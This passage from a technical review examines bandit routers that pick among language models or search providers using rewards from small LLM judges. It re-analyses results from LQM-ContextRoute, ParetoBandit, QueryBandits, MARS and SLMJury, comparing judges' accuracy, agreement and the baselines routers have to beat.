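| Web search (F1) | 0.581 | 442 ms | +2.18 | +0.85 |
| StrategyQA (accuracy) | 0.601 | 645 ms | +17.54 | +4.65 |
| StrategyQA without the weakest provider (F1) | 0.624 | 628 ms | +3.47 | +2.76 |
| Language models of 1, 7 and 30 billion parameters (F1) | 0.353 | 977 ms | +8.89 | +4.64 |
| SciFact retrieval (NDCG) | 0.711 | 196 ms | +2.91 | −0.46 |
| NFCorpus retrieval (NDCG) | 0.294 | 325 ms | +3.22 | −0.52 |

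LQM-ContextRoute beat SW-UCB in every pool, though it was often slower. On web search it averaged 442 ms, compared with about 325 ms for SW-UCB. Its lead there came entirely from questions on which the providers differed. It scored 4.42 points higher than SW-UCB on the 106 questions with a large gap between providers, and 0.49 points lower on the 85 with no gap. Results against ContextRoute, the additive router, were mixed, with ContextRoute doing slightly better on both retrieval pools and on web search under the step pattern.

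Tuning the additive reward removed much of LQM-ContextRoute's advantage. With α = 0.9, ContextRoute came within 0.28 points of it on web search and 0.84 points on StrategyQA, at nearly the same delay. SW-UCB improved even more on StrategyQA, cutting LQM-ContextRoute's lead from about 18 points to 3.3. In these three cases, 0.9 was both the best and the highest value tried, so a larger weight on quality might have closed more of the gap. The remaining differences are small for an experiment of this size, since the 50 seeds replay the same 200 web-search questions and cannot show how well a 0.3-point lead would carry over to new ones.

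The ratio score does have the advantage that it needed little tuning on web search, where halving or doubling L changed F1 by at most 0.29 points. But without the query's features, a router using the ratio scored 0.556 on web search, below the 0.573 of the additive router with those features. Adding the features raised the ratio router's score to 0.581.

Another problem is that the web-search simulation treats DuckDuckGo as the fast, weak provider that the ratio score is designed to avoid. When Chu and colleagues timed 270 live calls, DuckDuckGo was the slowest of the three providers, with a typical delay of 2 to 2.7 seconds. Once their connections were warm, Tavily typically took under 0.1 seconds and Brave about 0.3. Neither kind of reward favors a provider that is both slow and weak. When the researchers replayed the web-search questions with the measured delays, LQM-ContextRoute scored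 0.582 and SW-UCB 0.581, both clearly better than the 0.542 from always using Tavily.

### StrategyQA and the value of a guess

The paper's largest gain comes from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several unstated steps to answer, such as "Would Garfield enjoy a trip to Italy?" Of the three providers, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory and got 64.3% right, and Llama-3.2-1B got 52.0%. The third had Qwen-7B answer from DuckDuckGo search snippets and got only 12.3%.

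*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), which introduced the dataset, reports that always giving the more common answer gets 53.9% of the test questions right. Llama-3.2-1B therefore did no better than guessing. The search provider did far worse. Wrong answers alone are unlikely to produce such a low score on yes/no questions, so most of its responses probably contained no usable answer.

SW-UCB averaged about 42.6% on this pool. Picking among the three providers at random would average (64.3 + 52.0 + 12.3) / 3 = 42.9%, so with its original weights SW-UCB had learned nothing useful about quality. LQM-ContextRoute reached 60.1%. Always calling Qwen scored higher, at about 64%, but took 1,238 ms on average. It also missed the 1.5-second limit on 30% of calls, compared with 10% for LQM-ContextRoute.

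LQM-ContextRoute's 60.1% accuracy at 645 ms may not reflect skill in matching questions to providers. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial language model routers with a router that chose at random between two good models, at the same average cost. None of the commercial routers beat the random router, and some scored more than 10 points lower. A similar baseline for LQM-ContextRoute would send a random 52% of questions to Qwen and immediately answer "no" to the rest. It would have the same average delay as LQM-ContextRoute and get about 59.3% of questions right, less than a point below it.

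The offset problem also appears in this real dataset. Because guessing earns about half marks on yes/no questions, raw accuracy overstates how useful a weak provider is. An instant provider that always answered "no" would have a ratio score of 0.54. Qwen's score at its average delay would be 0.643 / 1.825, or about 0.35, so a router that strictly followed the ratio would stop calling Qwen.

The paper's live test was much smaller. An agent answered 30 questions with up to three steps each, using the three real search services and falling back on another when one failed. LQM-ContextRoute scored 0.3690, and always using Tavily scored 0.3681. Chu and colleagues treat this as a check on stability, since Tavily was the best choice throughout and routing could improve little on it. Thirty questions also give a bandit very little data for learning about three providers.

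They tested an outage by replaying stored agent runs on 100 questions, with Brave failing halfway through. When the agent could retry with another provider, always starting with Brave scored 0.400 and LQM-ContextRoute scored 0.304. Without that option, always starting with Brave scored 0.134 and LQM-ContextRoute scored 0.254. ContextRoute did slightly better than LQM-ContextRoute in both cases.

### Which runs learned from the judge

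Chu and colleagues write that the local Llama judge is the evaluator in their experiments, but their descriptions of the data suggest that most of the results rest on recorded scores.

| Runs | Apparent source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Web search, three providers | Recorded F1 scores |
| StrategyQA pools and language model pool | Recorded scores of answers to a fixed set of questions |
| SciFact and NFCorpus | Retrieval scores computed from known relevant documents |
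| Live agent test | Not specified |
| Judge check, two providers | Llama-3.2-1B in one set of runs, a 30-billion-parameter reference in the other |

For web search, the clearest evidence that the judge did not supply the rewards is that raw responses were stored only for Brave and DuckDuckGo. The judge would have needed Tavily's responses too to grade a three-provider replay. On SciFact, each retriever's quality came from an existing benchmark, BEIR, as an average over 300 test claims, so a judge had no text to grade. The evidence is weaker for the StrategyQA and language model pools. The judge may have supplied some of those rewards, but the paper reports no judge scores for them.

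The gains in the earlier table therefore mainly show how the ratio score performs with accurate feedback, and give little information about what a one-billion-parameter judge can do. StrategyQA would be hard for this judge, because the same model did no better than guessing on those questions and would have little basis for telling a correct "yes" from an incorrect one. It might still recognise a response that contains no answer, which could be enough to steer traffic away from the search provider.

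### The comparison with a 30-billion-parameter reference

In one experiment, Chu and colleagues tested the judge directly by training ContextRoute twice on two providers, Brave and DuckDuckGo, once with rewards from Llama-3.2-1B and once with rewards from a 30-billion-parameter reference. They then measured both routers' F1 against that reference.

| | Step | Rotation | Spike | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
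| F1 after learning from the 30B reward | 0.533 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.496 |
| F1 after learning from the 1B judge | 0.468 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.460 |
| Share kept | 87.8% | 97.6% | 92.8% | 92.6% |

The paper concludes from this that the small judge recovers 88% to 98% of the F1 reached with the large one. The result is hard to weigh because the paper doesn't give the judge's prompt, the number of questions in this test or any measure of agreement between the two sets of scores, such as a correlation or kappa. It is also unclear whether the "30B-oracle reward" is a judge's grade. Elsewhere in the study, Qwen3-30B is the reader that turns snippets into answers, which are then given an F1 score against the correct answers. If the reward is this F1 score, the experiment compares the small judge with an answer key rather than a larger judge.

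The percentages are ratios of total scores, which are high even for a router with no skill. A better measure is the recovery rate, which divides a router's or judge's gain over random choice by the gain that perfect selection would achieve. The two measures differ widely on LLMRouterBench, a benchmark of 33 models on 21 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the benchmark's average scores as 48.8 for random choice, 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for perfect selection. Random choice therefore scores 68% as high as the best router, and the best single model scores 95% as high. Their recovery rates are 0% and 45%, compared with 54% for the best router.

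With only two providers, the floor is higher than it looks. Chu and colleagues mention that always using Brave had the highest F1 in this test, above both trained routers. A fixed choice that ignored the judge would thus have kept more than 100% of what the 30B-trained router achieved. A coin toss between the two providers would have kept at least 50%, even if every DuckDuckGo response had been worthless, because half the requests would still have gone to Brave. (This ignores differences in how often overloaded providers fail.)

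The amount above 50% depends on DuckDuckGo's F1, which the paper doesn't report for this test. The next table, also not from the paper, uses an assumed F1 of 0.55 for Brave and several possible values for DuckDuckGo. For the routers, it uses the averages over the four load patterns, 0.518 for the 30B-trained router and 0.480 for the 1B-trained one. The last column shows the share of the 30B-trained router's gain over random choice that the 1B-trained router kept.

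| Assumed F1 of DuckDuckGo | F1 of random choice | Random choice as a share of the 30B-trained router's F1 | Share of the gain over random kept with the 1B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.325 | 63% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 0.375 | 72% | 73% |
| 0.30 | 0.425 | 82% | 59% |
| 0.40 | 0.475 | 92% | 12% |

The published figures are therefore consistent with the router learning either most of what it would learn from the reference or almost nothing. Reporting the F1 of each provider alone would have shown which is closer to the truth.

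Delay further complicates the comparison. ContextRoute's reward penalizes delay, and both versions of the router faced the same kinds of delays. The penalty favored avoiding overloaded providers in both versions, however the judge scored their responses. This shared signal may account for some of the similarity between their results. The penalty could also explain why the 30B-trained router did worse than always using Brave, since the router was trading some quality for speed. Exploration would also have lowered its quality somewhat.

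A good result here also wouldn't show that the judge grades individual responses well. Noise in single grades averages out, and with two providers to rank, the judge only has to give Brave a slightly higher average grade. Benchmarks such as *SLMJury* (2026), which covers 16 small judges, test grading directly.

Finally, the check used ContextRoute and not LQM-ContextRoute, which uses a ratio score instead of an additive one. If Llama-3.2-1B gives most responses similar, high grades, an additive router that weights quality heavily enough could still learn to choose a slower and better provider. LQM-ContextRoute might not, because dividing by delay can lower a slow provider's score far more than its slightly higher grades raise it. The paper does not compare the two judges with LQM-ContextRoute, so it does not show whether this happens in practice.

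## Routing experiments that swap one judge for another

In April 2026, Taberner-Miller tested ParetoBandit with three judges and published each model's average score, the agreement between judges, and the result of learning from each judge. These figures are missing for LQM-ContextRoute.

ParetoBandit turns each prompt into 26 numbers and uses LinUCB to estimate how well each model will answer. It then subtracts a penalty for price, part of which is fixed. The rest rises when recent spending exceeds the operator's budget and falls when spending drops below it. The whole decision takes about 10 milliseconds. Because models and prices change, the router discounts old scores. A score keeps about 37% of its original weight after 333 further requests and about 5% after 1,000.

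### Three judges with one rubric

In the main experiments, the router always learned from DeepSeek-R1's scores. To test whether the choice of judge mattered, Taberner-Miller drew 2,000 prompts from nine benchmarks covering exam knowledge, maths, common sense and coding. Gemini-2.5-Pro, Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-8B had each answered every prompt, giving 6,000 answers. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scored the same answers with R1's rubric. Each judge saw the prompt and one answer, without an answer key, and wrote a short analysis before scoring.

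These judges are all capable hosted models, so the experiment shows what happens when one replaces another but doesn't directly test a small local judge with a few billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini, the lighter version of GPT-4.1, comes closest to a lightweight judge, although R1 cost the least per evaluation.

| Model | Average score from R1 | Average score from GPT-4.1-mini | Average score from Claude |
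|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.935 | 0.964 | 0.928 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.923 | 0.952 | 0.915 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.798 | 0.857 | 0.779 |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, and every gap is larger than chance would explain. Llama is easy to place last because it trails the others by about 0.1 or more, but Gemini leads Mistral by only 0.012 or 0.013.

GPT-4.1-mini scored answers 0.039 higher than R1 on average. The difference was about 0.03 for Gemini and Mistral but 0.06 for Llama, so the gap between Llama and the other two was smaller in GPT-4.1-mini's scores. A uniform offset would cancel, but a smaller gap can change the best choice once price counts. At ParetoBandit's default price weight, the fixed penalty is zero for Llama, 0.100 for Mistral and 0.175 for Gemini. Both judges rate Mistral above Llama before the penalty. After the penalty, Mistral still leads by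 0.823 to 0.798 on R1's averages, but Llama leads by 0.857 to 0.852 on GPT-4.1-mini's. This calculation is not in the paper, and the router decides request by request instead of on overall averages.

### Learning from each judge

Taberner-Miller next trained the router separately on each judge's scores. Each time, the router started with no data and trained on 672 prompts before Taberner-Miller began summing its regret over the other 1,328. With no budget limit, the router had 52% less regret than random choice when trained on R1's scores, 54% less with GPT-4.1-mini's and 61% less with Claude's. The pattern was similar under three budget limits.

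Each of these figures is based on scores from the same judge used to train the router. They show that a router can learn to predict each of the three judges' scores, but not that a router trained on GPT-4.1-mini's scores would do well when evaluated with R1's. The paper doesn't report a test of this, which would require training on one judge's scores and measuring regret with another's.

Much of the improvement could come just from avoiding Llama. In the table below, the first two rows are published results and the last two are estimates that are not in the paper. Each estimate is 1,328 times the difference between the average score of perfect selection (0.966 for R1, 0.979 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.948 for Claude) and the average score of the strategy. The same method reproduces the published figures for random choice to within about 1.

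| Regret over 1,328 prompts | R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among three models | 106.2 | 71.9 | 97.6 |
| Trained router | 51.0 | 32.8 | 37.6 |
| Coin toss between Gemini and Mistral | 49 | 28 | 35 |
| Always Gemini | 41 | 20 | 27 |

Picking between the two good models at random would have matched or slightly beaten the trained router, whichever judge did the scoring. Always using Gemini would have done better still.

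This was a hard test for the router because it started without any earlier data. When ParetoBandit started with data collected in advance and had no budget limit, it averaged 0.933 on the main test set, compared with 0.932 for always using Gemini. So even in the favourable case, choosing a model for each prompt added almost no quality with this pool of models. The benefit of routing was lower cost, since with a budget of $0.00023 per request, the router kept 92% of Gemini's quality at 2% of its price.

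### Agreement on single answers and prompts

Over the 6,000 answers, the lighter judge, GPT-4.1-mini, tracked R1 at least as well as Claude did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.66 versus 0.63. Two judges' scores for the same answer typically differed by about 0.075, which is a lot when most scores lie between 0.8 and 1.0. Part of the correlation comes from judges agreeing on which prompts are hard, which doesn't help a router choose between models.

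The spread of these differences gives a rough estimate of how many scores a router would need to tell Gemini from Mistral. For 95% of answers, GPT-4.1-mini's score was between 0.23 below and 0.37 above R1's, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.15. If that is the noise in the reward, detecting a gap of 0.012 at two standard errors takes about 1,300 scores per model. With its discounting, ParetoBandit retains evidence equivalent to about 333 requests, shared among all three models.

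For choosing a model, it matters more whether two judges give their top score to the same one. GPT-4.1-mini and R1 did so for 51% of prompts, and Claude and R1 for 48%. Random picks among three models would match 33% of the time.

Taberner-Miller argues that this disagreement does little harm because it clusters on prompts where the models are nearly tied, but the paper's breakdown by the gap between R1's scores does not support this.

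| Gap between models, by R1's scores | Prompts | GPT-4.1-mini picks R1's best model | Claude picks R1's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.05 | 603 | 57.5% | 48.3% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 367 | 37.6% | 37.9% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 294 | 44.9% | 39.5% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 184 | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| 0.30 or more | 552 | 56.3% | 58.0% |

GPT-4.1-mini agreed with R1 about as often on prompts with the smallest gaps as on those with the largest. Prompts with a gap under 0.05 make up 30% of the sample and account for 26% of GPT-4.1-mini's disagreements with R1 and 30% of Claude's, so neither model's disagreements are concentrated among small-gap prompts.

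Agreement on the full ranking of the three models does improve with the gap. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement among the judges to 1 for identical rankings, rises from 0.17 to 0.71. A likely reason is that large gaps mostly occur when Llama fails. All the judges then put Llama last but still disagree on how to order Gemini and Mistral.

### What the disagreement costs

Taberner-Miller also directly measured how much reward is lost when one judge replaces another. For each prompt, one judge picked the model it scored highest, and a second judge's scores were used to measure how good the picks were. GPT-4.1-mini's picks averaged 0.926 by R1's scores, compared with 0.966 for R1's own picks, so GPT-4.1-mini captured 95.8% of the best possible reward.

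That percentage overstates the judge's skill, because random choice would capture 92%. GPT-4.1-mini's picks achieved only about half of the possible gain over random choice (the recovery rate). They also scored lower than always choosing Gemini, which requires no judge and earns 0.935 by R1's scores. The next table extends this comparison, which the paper does not make, to every pair of judges.

| Judge that picks | Judge that scores | Score of the picks | Score of always Gemini | Recovery rate of the picks | Recovery rate of always Gemini |
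|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | R1 | 0.926 | 0.935 | 50% | 62% |
| Claude | R1 | 0.926 | 0.935 | 50% | 62% |
| R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.955 | 0.964 | 56% | 73% |
| Claude | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.953 | 0.964 | 52% | 73% |
| R1 | Claude | 0.923 | 0.928 | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Claude | 0.915 | 0.928 | 55% | 73% |

Always choosing Gemini beats following the judge's picks in all six cases, by 0.005 to 0.013. R1's picks also fall short, so the problem isn't specific to the cheap judge. When a judge scores three similar answers, it often gives the top score to one it overrated by chance, so its picks look much better by its own scores than by another judge's.

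The losses extend beyond near-ties. GPT-4.1-mini's picks lose an average of 0.040 per prompt by R1's scores. The two judges differ on 49% of prompts, so the average loss per disagreement is about 0.08, several times Gemini's average lead over Mistral. Prompts with a gap under 0.05 account for at most 16% of the total loss.

This comparison does not account for price. Gemini costs about 28 times as much per request as Mistral and over 500 times as much as Llama, so picks that include the cheaper models save money. An operator might accept a 0.009 loss in quality to save that money.

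The result also depends on how ties were broken, which the paper does not explain. Most scores fall between 0.8 and 1.0, so a judge may often give two or three models the same top score. Suppose a judge tied all three models on 30% of prompts, and the models differed as much on those prompts as on the rest. Giving those prompts to Gemini instead of a random model would raise the average by about 0.015 on R1's scale, more than the shortfall. Results on the prompts with the smallest gaps hint that ties matter. The judges' rankings barely match there, yet GPT-4.1-mini picks R1's best model 57.5% of the time. A fixed order for breaking ties could produce this, because two judges that both score a tie would count as agreeing.

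Chance errors would also affect a router less than they affect these picks, because a router averages scores over many similar prompts. The comparison is therefore a better guide to how well a judge selects among finished answers than to how well its scores train a router.

Averaging the three judges' scores shrank the typical gap between models by 30% compared with R1 alone. Putting the judges on a common scale before averaging reduced this shrinkage by less than 3 percentage points, so Taberner-Miller attributes it to real disagreement among the judges, but still treats R1's large gaps as a reason to prefer it. Large gaps are useful to a router only if they reflect quality, and a judge that scored at random would produce large gaps too. Taberner-Miller compares the judges only with one another, although all nine benchmarks include correct answers or tests that could have been used to check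 R1's gaps.

### Judges with the answer in hand

*No One Size Fits All* checks whether other judges would give the same verdicts as its GPT-4o judge. Its system, QueryBandits, has five arms, each a way of rewriting a question, such as simplifying it or adding detail. GPT-4o answers the rewritten question, and the judge marks the answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. The verdict makes up 60% of the reward, and the rest comes from two measures of the answer's textual similarity to the reference.

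Using the judge's verdict alone made the reward nearly binary, which hurt exploration. The similarity measures avoid this by giving partial credit to nearly correct answers. They seem to help the learner more than they improve accuracy. On 1,000 human-labelled examples, a correct answer received a higher combined reward than a wrong one about 97% of the time, and changing the judge's weight by 0.2 in either direction barely affected that rate. A router without reference answers could instead use the judge's probability of "yes" as a graded reward.

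For the judge check, five OpenAI models labelled answers to 1,000 questions. The paper reports about 90% agreement between pairs of models and a mean kappa of about 0.79, although the kappas it lists for the ten pairs average 0.77. The results for the smallest model, GPT-5-nano, differ noticeably from the rest.

| Pair of judges | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 96.0% | 0.92 |
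| GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini | 90.3% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 88.2% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano | 82.3% | 0.64 |

GPT-5-mini could replace GPT-5 with little change in the verdicts. Replacing GPT-4o, the judge that supplied the rewards, with GPT-5-nano would change more than one verdict in six. Judges that lack a reference answer, or come from different developers, would probably agree less than these five do. The paper does not report a bandit trained on another judge's verdicts, so it does not show how much the changed verdicts would affect which rewrites the bandit learns to choose.

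### One judge for training and another for evaluation

*MARS* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to grade replies for training the router and GPT-4o to grade the final benchmark results. The system serves assistants whose conversations run over many sessions. Before each reply, a controller model with 7 billion parameters selects the earlier material to include. LinUCB then picks one of four models, ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-4o.

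GPT-4o-mini gives six scores from 0 to 5 and flags failures such as drifting off topic. MARS combines these, along with some automatic checks, into

quality = 0.45 × memory use + 0.40 × correctness + 0.15 × answer quality − penalties

and keeps the result between 0 and 1. It then subtracts the cost of generating the reply, multiplied by 0.002 in the main experiments. If the formula takes cost in dollars, as the reported averages suggest, a two-cent reply loses only 0.00004. The judge-based quality score is then practically the whole reward.

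One of the six scores, which rates whether the selected model was adequate for the task, could introduce an arm bias. The judge's prompt may include details of the router's decision, and if those details name the model, the judge could score GPT-4o on its reputation instead of its reply. On the main benchmark, this score is a third of the memory component, so one undeserved point out of five would add 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 to the reward, which is hundreds of times the penalty on a two-cent reply.

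The main benchmark, RealMem, has 1,415 questions about the long histories of ten personas. MARS scored 0.741, compared with 0.754 for GPT-4o with the full history, at 14.5% of the cost. But MARS also changes what the models read, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of learning from a judge. Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating it by freezing the router in its initial state on three of the personas, which lowered the score from 0.744 to 0.422. The frozen router sent 99.6% of turns to Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest model. Almost any feedback that moved traffic to larger models would have helped, so the drop is a poor measure of the judge's accuracy. A more informative baseline would have used the same memory system and always called GPT-4o.

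Judging was also fairly expensive. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o-mini's grades cost $5.88, on top of $26.65 for the replies and the controller. With a different memory system, answering every question with Qwen2.5-72B cost $3.51. A hosted judge can therefore cost more than the cheaper models it grades, partly because its input includes the conversation history as well as the reply. A local judge would avoid the fee but would still have to process all that text.

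Wang and colleagues did not try a different judge for training. They point out that the router needs only a single number for each reply, and that this number could also come from user ratings, accepted edits, completed tasks, preference comparisons, automatic checks of a workflow, or an organisation's own quality audits. Some of these measure success more directly than a judge does, but most would cover only some replies, and task completion may not be known until many turns later.

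## Benchmarks comparing small judges with reference scores

Benchmarks test a judge's grading apart from the rest of the router. Researchers give several judges the same answers and compare their grades with a standard, such as an answer key or the grades given by a larger model or by humans. *SLMJury*, published in June 2026, tested 16 small judges this way. The judges have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 families. None had been specially trained to judge.

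### Right-or-wrong verdicts from 16 judges

In the main test, two "student" models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered 32,412 questions from eight datasets in maths, science and common-sense reasoning. Each judge received the question, the correct answer and the student's response, and marked the response correct or incorrect. This produced 64,824 judgments per setting. A program determined the right verdict by extracting the student's final answer and comparing it with the answer key.

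The researchers tested the judges with two output limits. The 10-token limit required a one-word reply, while the 8,192-token limit let a judge reason before giving a verdict. Three of the Phi-4 models always reason at length, so the researchers tested them only with the larger limit.

About 68% of the students' responses were correct, so a judge that marked everything correct would score about 68%. The table's last column, which is not in the paper, shows the share of that judge's errors that each real judge avoided in its better setting.

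| Judge | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Accuracy, 8,192 tokens | Share of errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 67.92% | 76.37% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 43.15% | 65.53% | −9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 73.92% | 79.91% | 36% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 | 84.11% | 85.96% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 79.76% | 81.77% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 77.65% | 76.89% | 29% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 88.22% | 87.61% | 63% |
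| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | 3.8 | – | 83.32% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 87.56% | 87.81% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 77.45% | 86.62% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 86.79% | 83.70% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 88.96% | 87.43% | 65% |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 89.55% | 87.17% | 67% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14 | – | 88.24% | 63% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 | – | 88.75% | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 89.51% | 87.93% | 67% |

Phi-4 was the most accurate, but Phi-4-mini came within 1.4 points of it with about a quarter of the parameters. Llama-3.2-1B, the judge in Chu and colleagues' router, did worse in both settings than a judge that marks everything as correct.

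The effect of easy questions is clearest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Qwen2.5-32B answered 95% of them correctly and Llama-3.1-8B 82%, so a judge that always said "correct" would score 89%. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy of 89.2% with 10 tokens is therefore no evidence that it can tell right answers from wrong ones. Llama-3.2-1B scored 31.5%, so it accepted at most 35% of the correct responses.

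A router needs a judge's pass rate to rise with response quality, which depends on how often the judge accepts wrong responses and how often it rejects right ones. *SLMJury* reports that 60% to 65% of the top three judges' errors were wrong responses marked correct. This implies that Phi-4 accepted about a fifth of wrong responses and rejected about 6% of right ones. Its pass rate would then rise by about 0.74 percentage points for each point of true accuracy, which is the slope in the earlier model of judge errors. Two arms that are right 80% and 70% of the time would have pass rates about 7 points apart if the judge had the same error rates on both.

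The best judges may be better than their scores suggest. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, six Qwen 3 and Phi-4 judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% with the larger limit. The program may have misread the student's choice in many responses, so that every good judge was marked wrong on the same ones. This seems more likely than the paper's explanation, which is that the questions require common sense, because the judges were given the correct option and only had to check whether the student had chosen it. HellaSwag accounts for about 60% of Phi-4's errors, so such misreadings would lower its overall score considerably.

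### When reasoning helps a judge

Eight of the 13 judges tested with both token limits checked maths more accurately when limited to 10 tokens than when they had room to reason first. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM-Plus, a collection of altered GSM8K problems, fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when it could reason first. Most of its additional errors were on responses with partly correct working and a wrong final answer. It followed the working and accepted the conclusion, although it only had to compare two numbers.

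On the common-sense datasets, eight of the 13 did better with reasoning. Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, where the student has to work out which of two things a sentence refers to.

These results have limited relevance to a live router, because every judge was given the correct answer. The researchers describe judging without it as a distinct and harder task, which they leave for future work. Without the correct answer, a judge has to solve a maths question itself or find the mistake in the response, rather than just compare two numbers, so reasoning is much more useful.

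*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three Qwen 3 models on this harder task. Each judge chose the better of two answers to RewardBench prompts, without a reference answer. The researchers showed every pair in both orders so that favoring the first or second position could not raise the score. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Thinking | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
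|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Off | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | On | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Off | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | On | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Off | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | On | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% |

Thinking raised the average by about 10 points for all three models, and Qwen3-1.7B with thinking nearly matched Qwen3-4B without it. The largest gains were on reasoning questions, where the judge has to check the work. The two larger models also made some of their largest gains on Chat Hard, which contains pairs with subtle differences. The smallest model stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety even with thinking.

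This seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Wang, Zhang and Choi that Llama-3.1-8B judged less accurately when it explained itself first. An important difference is that Qwen 3's developers trained it to reason before answering, while Llama-3.1-8B explained itself only because the prompt asked it to.

For Qwen3-4B, thinking required 1.8 times as much computation on average. Waiting time can increase by more than that, because a model generates its reasoning one token at a time but processes many prompt tokens at once. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead required about eight times the computation and raised the average by only 4.5 points.

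Jayarao and colleagues also tested giving the judge a reference answer from a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With thinking off, the reference raised Qwen3-4B's average from 79.1% to 85.3% and Qwen3-1.7B's from 67.6% to 70.9%. Qwen3-0.6B got slightly worse, so a judge apparently needs some ability to use a reference. On safety questions, a rubric helped more than thinking did, and Qwen3-4B reached 95.3% with a rubric and no thinking.

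Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge more consistent. When the order of the two answers was swapped, its verdict stayed the same 83% of the time without thinking and 91% with it. Order does not matter for a router's judge that sees one answer at a time, but length still does. When another model padded the worse answer with extra words, the judge's consistency was 74% without thinking and 83% with it. Either version could still give an undeserved advantage to an arm that writes long answers.

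### Instructions, juries and debates

Developers often start a judge's prompt by giving the judge a role. *SLMJury* tested six such roles, including a strict academic reviewer, a lenient teacher, a safety auditor and an industry professional, on five judges. The role barely affected the strongest judges. With 10 tokens, Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by 0.08 points across the six roles and Phi-4's by 0.55.

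The accuracy of weaker judges changed more with the role they were given. The lenient role lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6% because the model began accepting wrong answers with plausible working. The strict role lowered Phi-4-mini's from 87.6% to 75.7% when it had 8,192 tokens, because its reasoning led it to reject correct answers. With 10 tokens, the same role lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 points. All six roles improved the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's one-word verdicts, by 0.8 to 2.2 points.

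Rewriting the judge's instructions while a router is learning can therefore bias its comparison of the arms, just as switching judges can.

The researchers also had every possible group of three from the five most accurate judges decide by majority vote. If each judge were wrong 10.5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only 3.1% of the time. The ten groups were wrong 10.4% to 11.2% of the time. The best group was 89.61% accurate, 0.06 points better than Phi-4 alone, a difference within the margin of error.

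Voting failed because the judges made the same errors. The paper treats this overlap as a property of strong judges. If the program that produced the labels misread some students' answers, some of these shared errors come from wrong labels, and no jury could have removed them. The result is therefore weak evidence about juries that grade answers without a key.

In each debate, three judges gave verdicts, read and criticised each other's reasoning, and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds, until they agreed or a majority vote decided. All seven debates with the full 8,192 tokens were less accurate than their best member alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for one copy, and Qwen3-4B debating two weaker models scored 84.5%. When the three copies initially disagreed, the others' reasoning led a correct judge to change its verdict in 35% to 40% of cases.

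### Open-ended scores against much larger judges

For part of its evaluation, *SLMJury* gave the judges no answer key and used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations covering tasks such as writing, maths and coding. The two reference judges were GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which have 120 and 397 billion parameters. They and the small judges used the same prompt to rate each student's conversations from 1 to 5. This test is the closest in the paper to a router's situation, because the judge sees one response and has nothing to check it against.

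A second dataset, SummEval, has 1,600 news article summaries rated by human experts. Judges rated each summary's coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

The table gives Spearman correlations with the reference ratings. It leaves out three models of up to 3 billion parameters whose correlations on MT-Bench were below 0.06. The second column shows which models have a built-in thinking mode. The researchers switched this mode on for runs with an 8,192-token limit, including those shown here. The prompts did not ask for an explanation, so the other models probably gave their scores straight away.

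| Judge | Thinking mode | MT-Bench, against large judges | SummEval, against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning (14B) | Yes | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | Yes | 0.50 | 0.49 |
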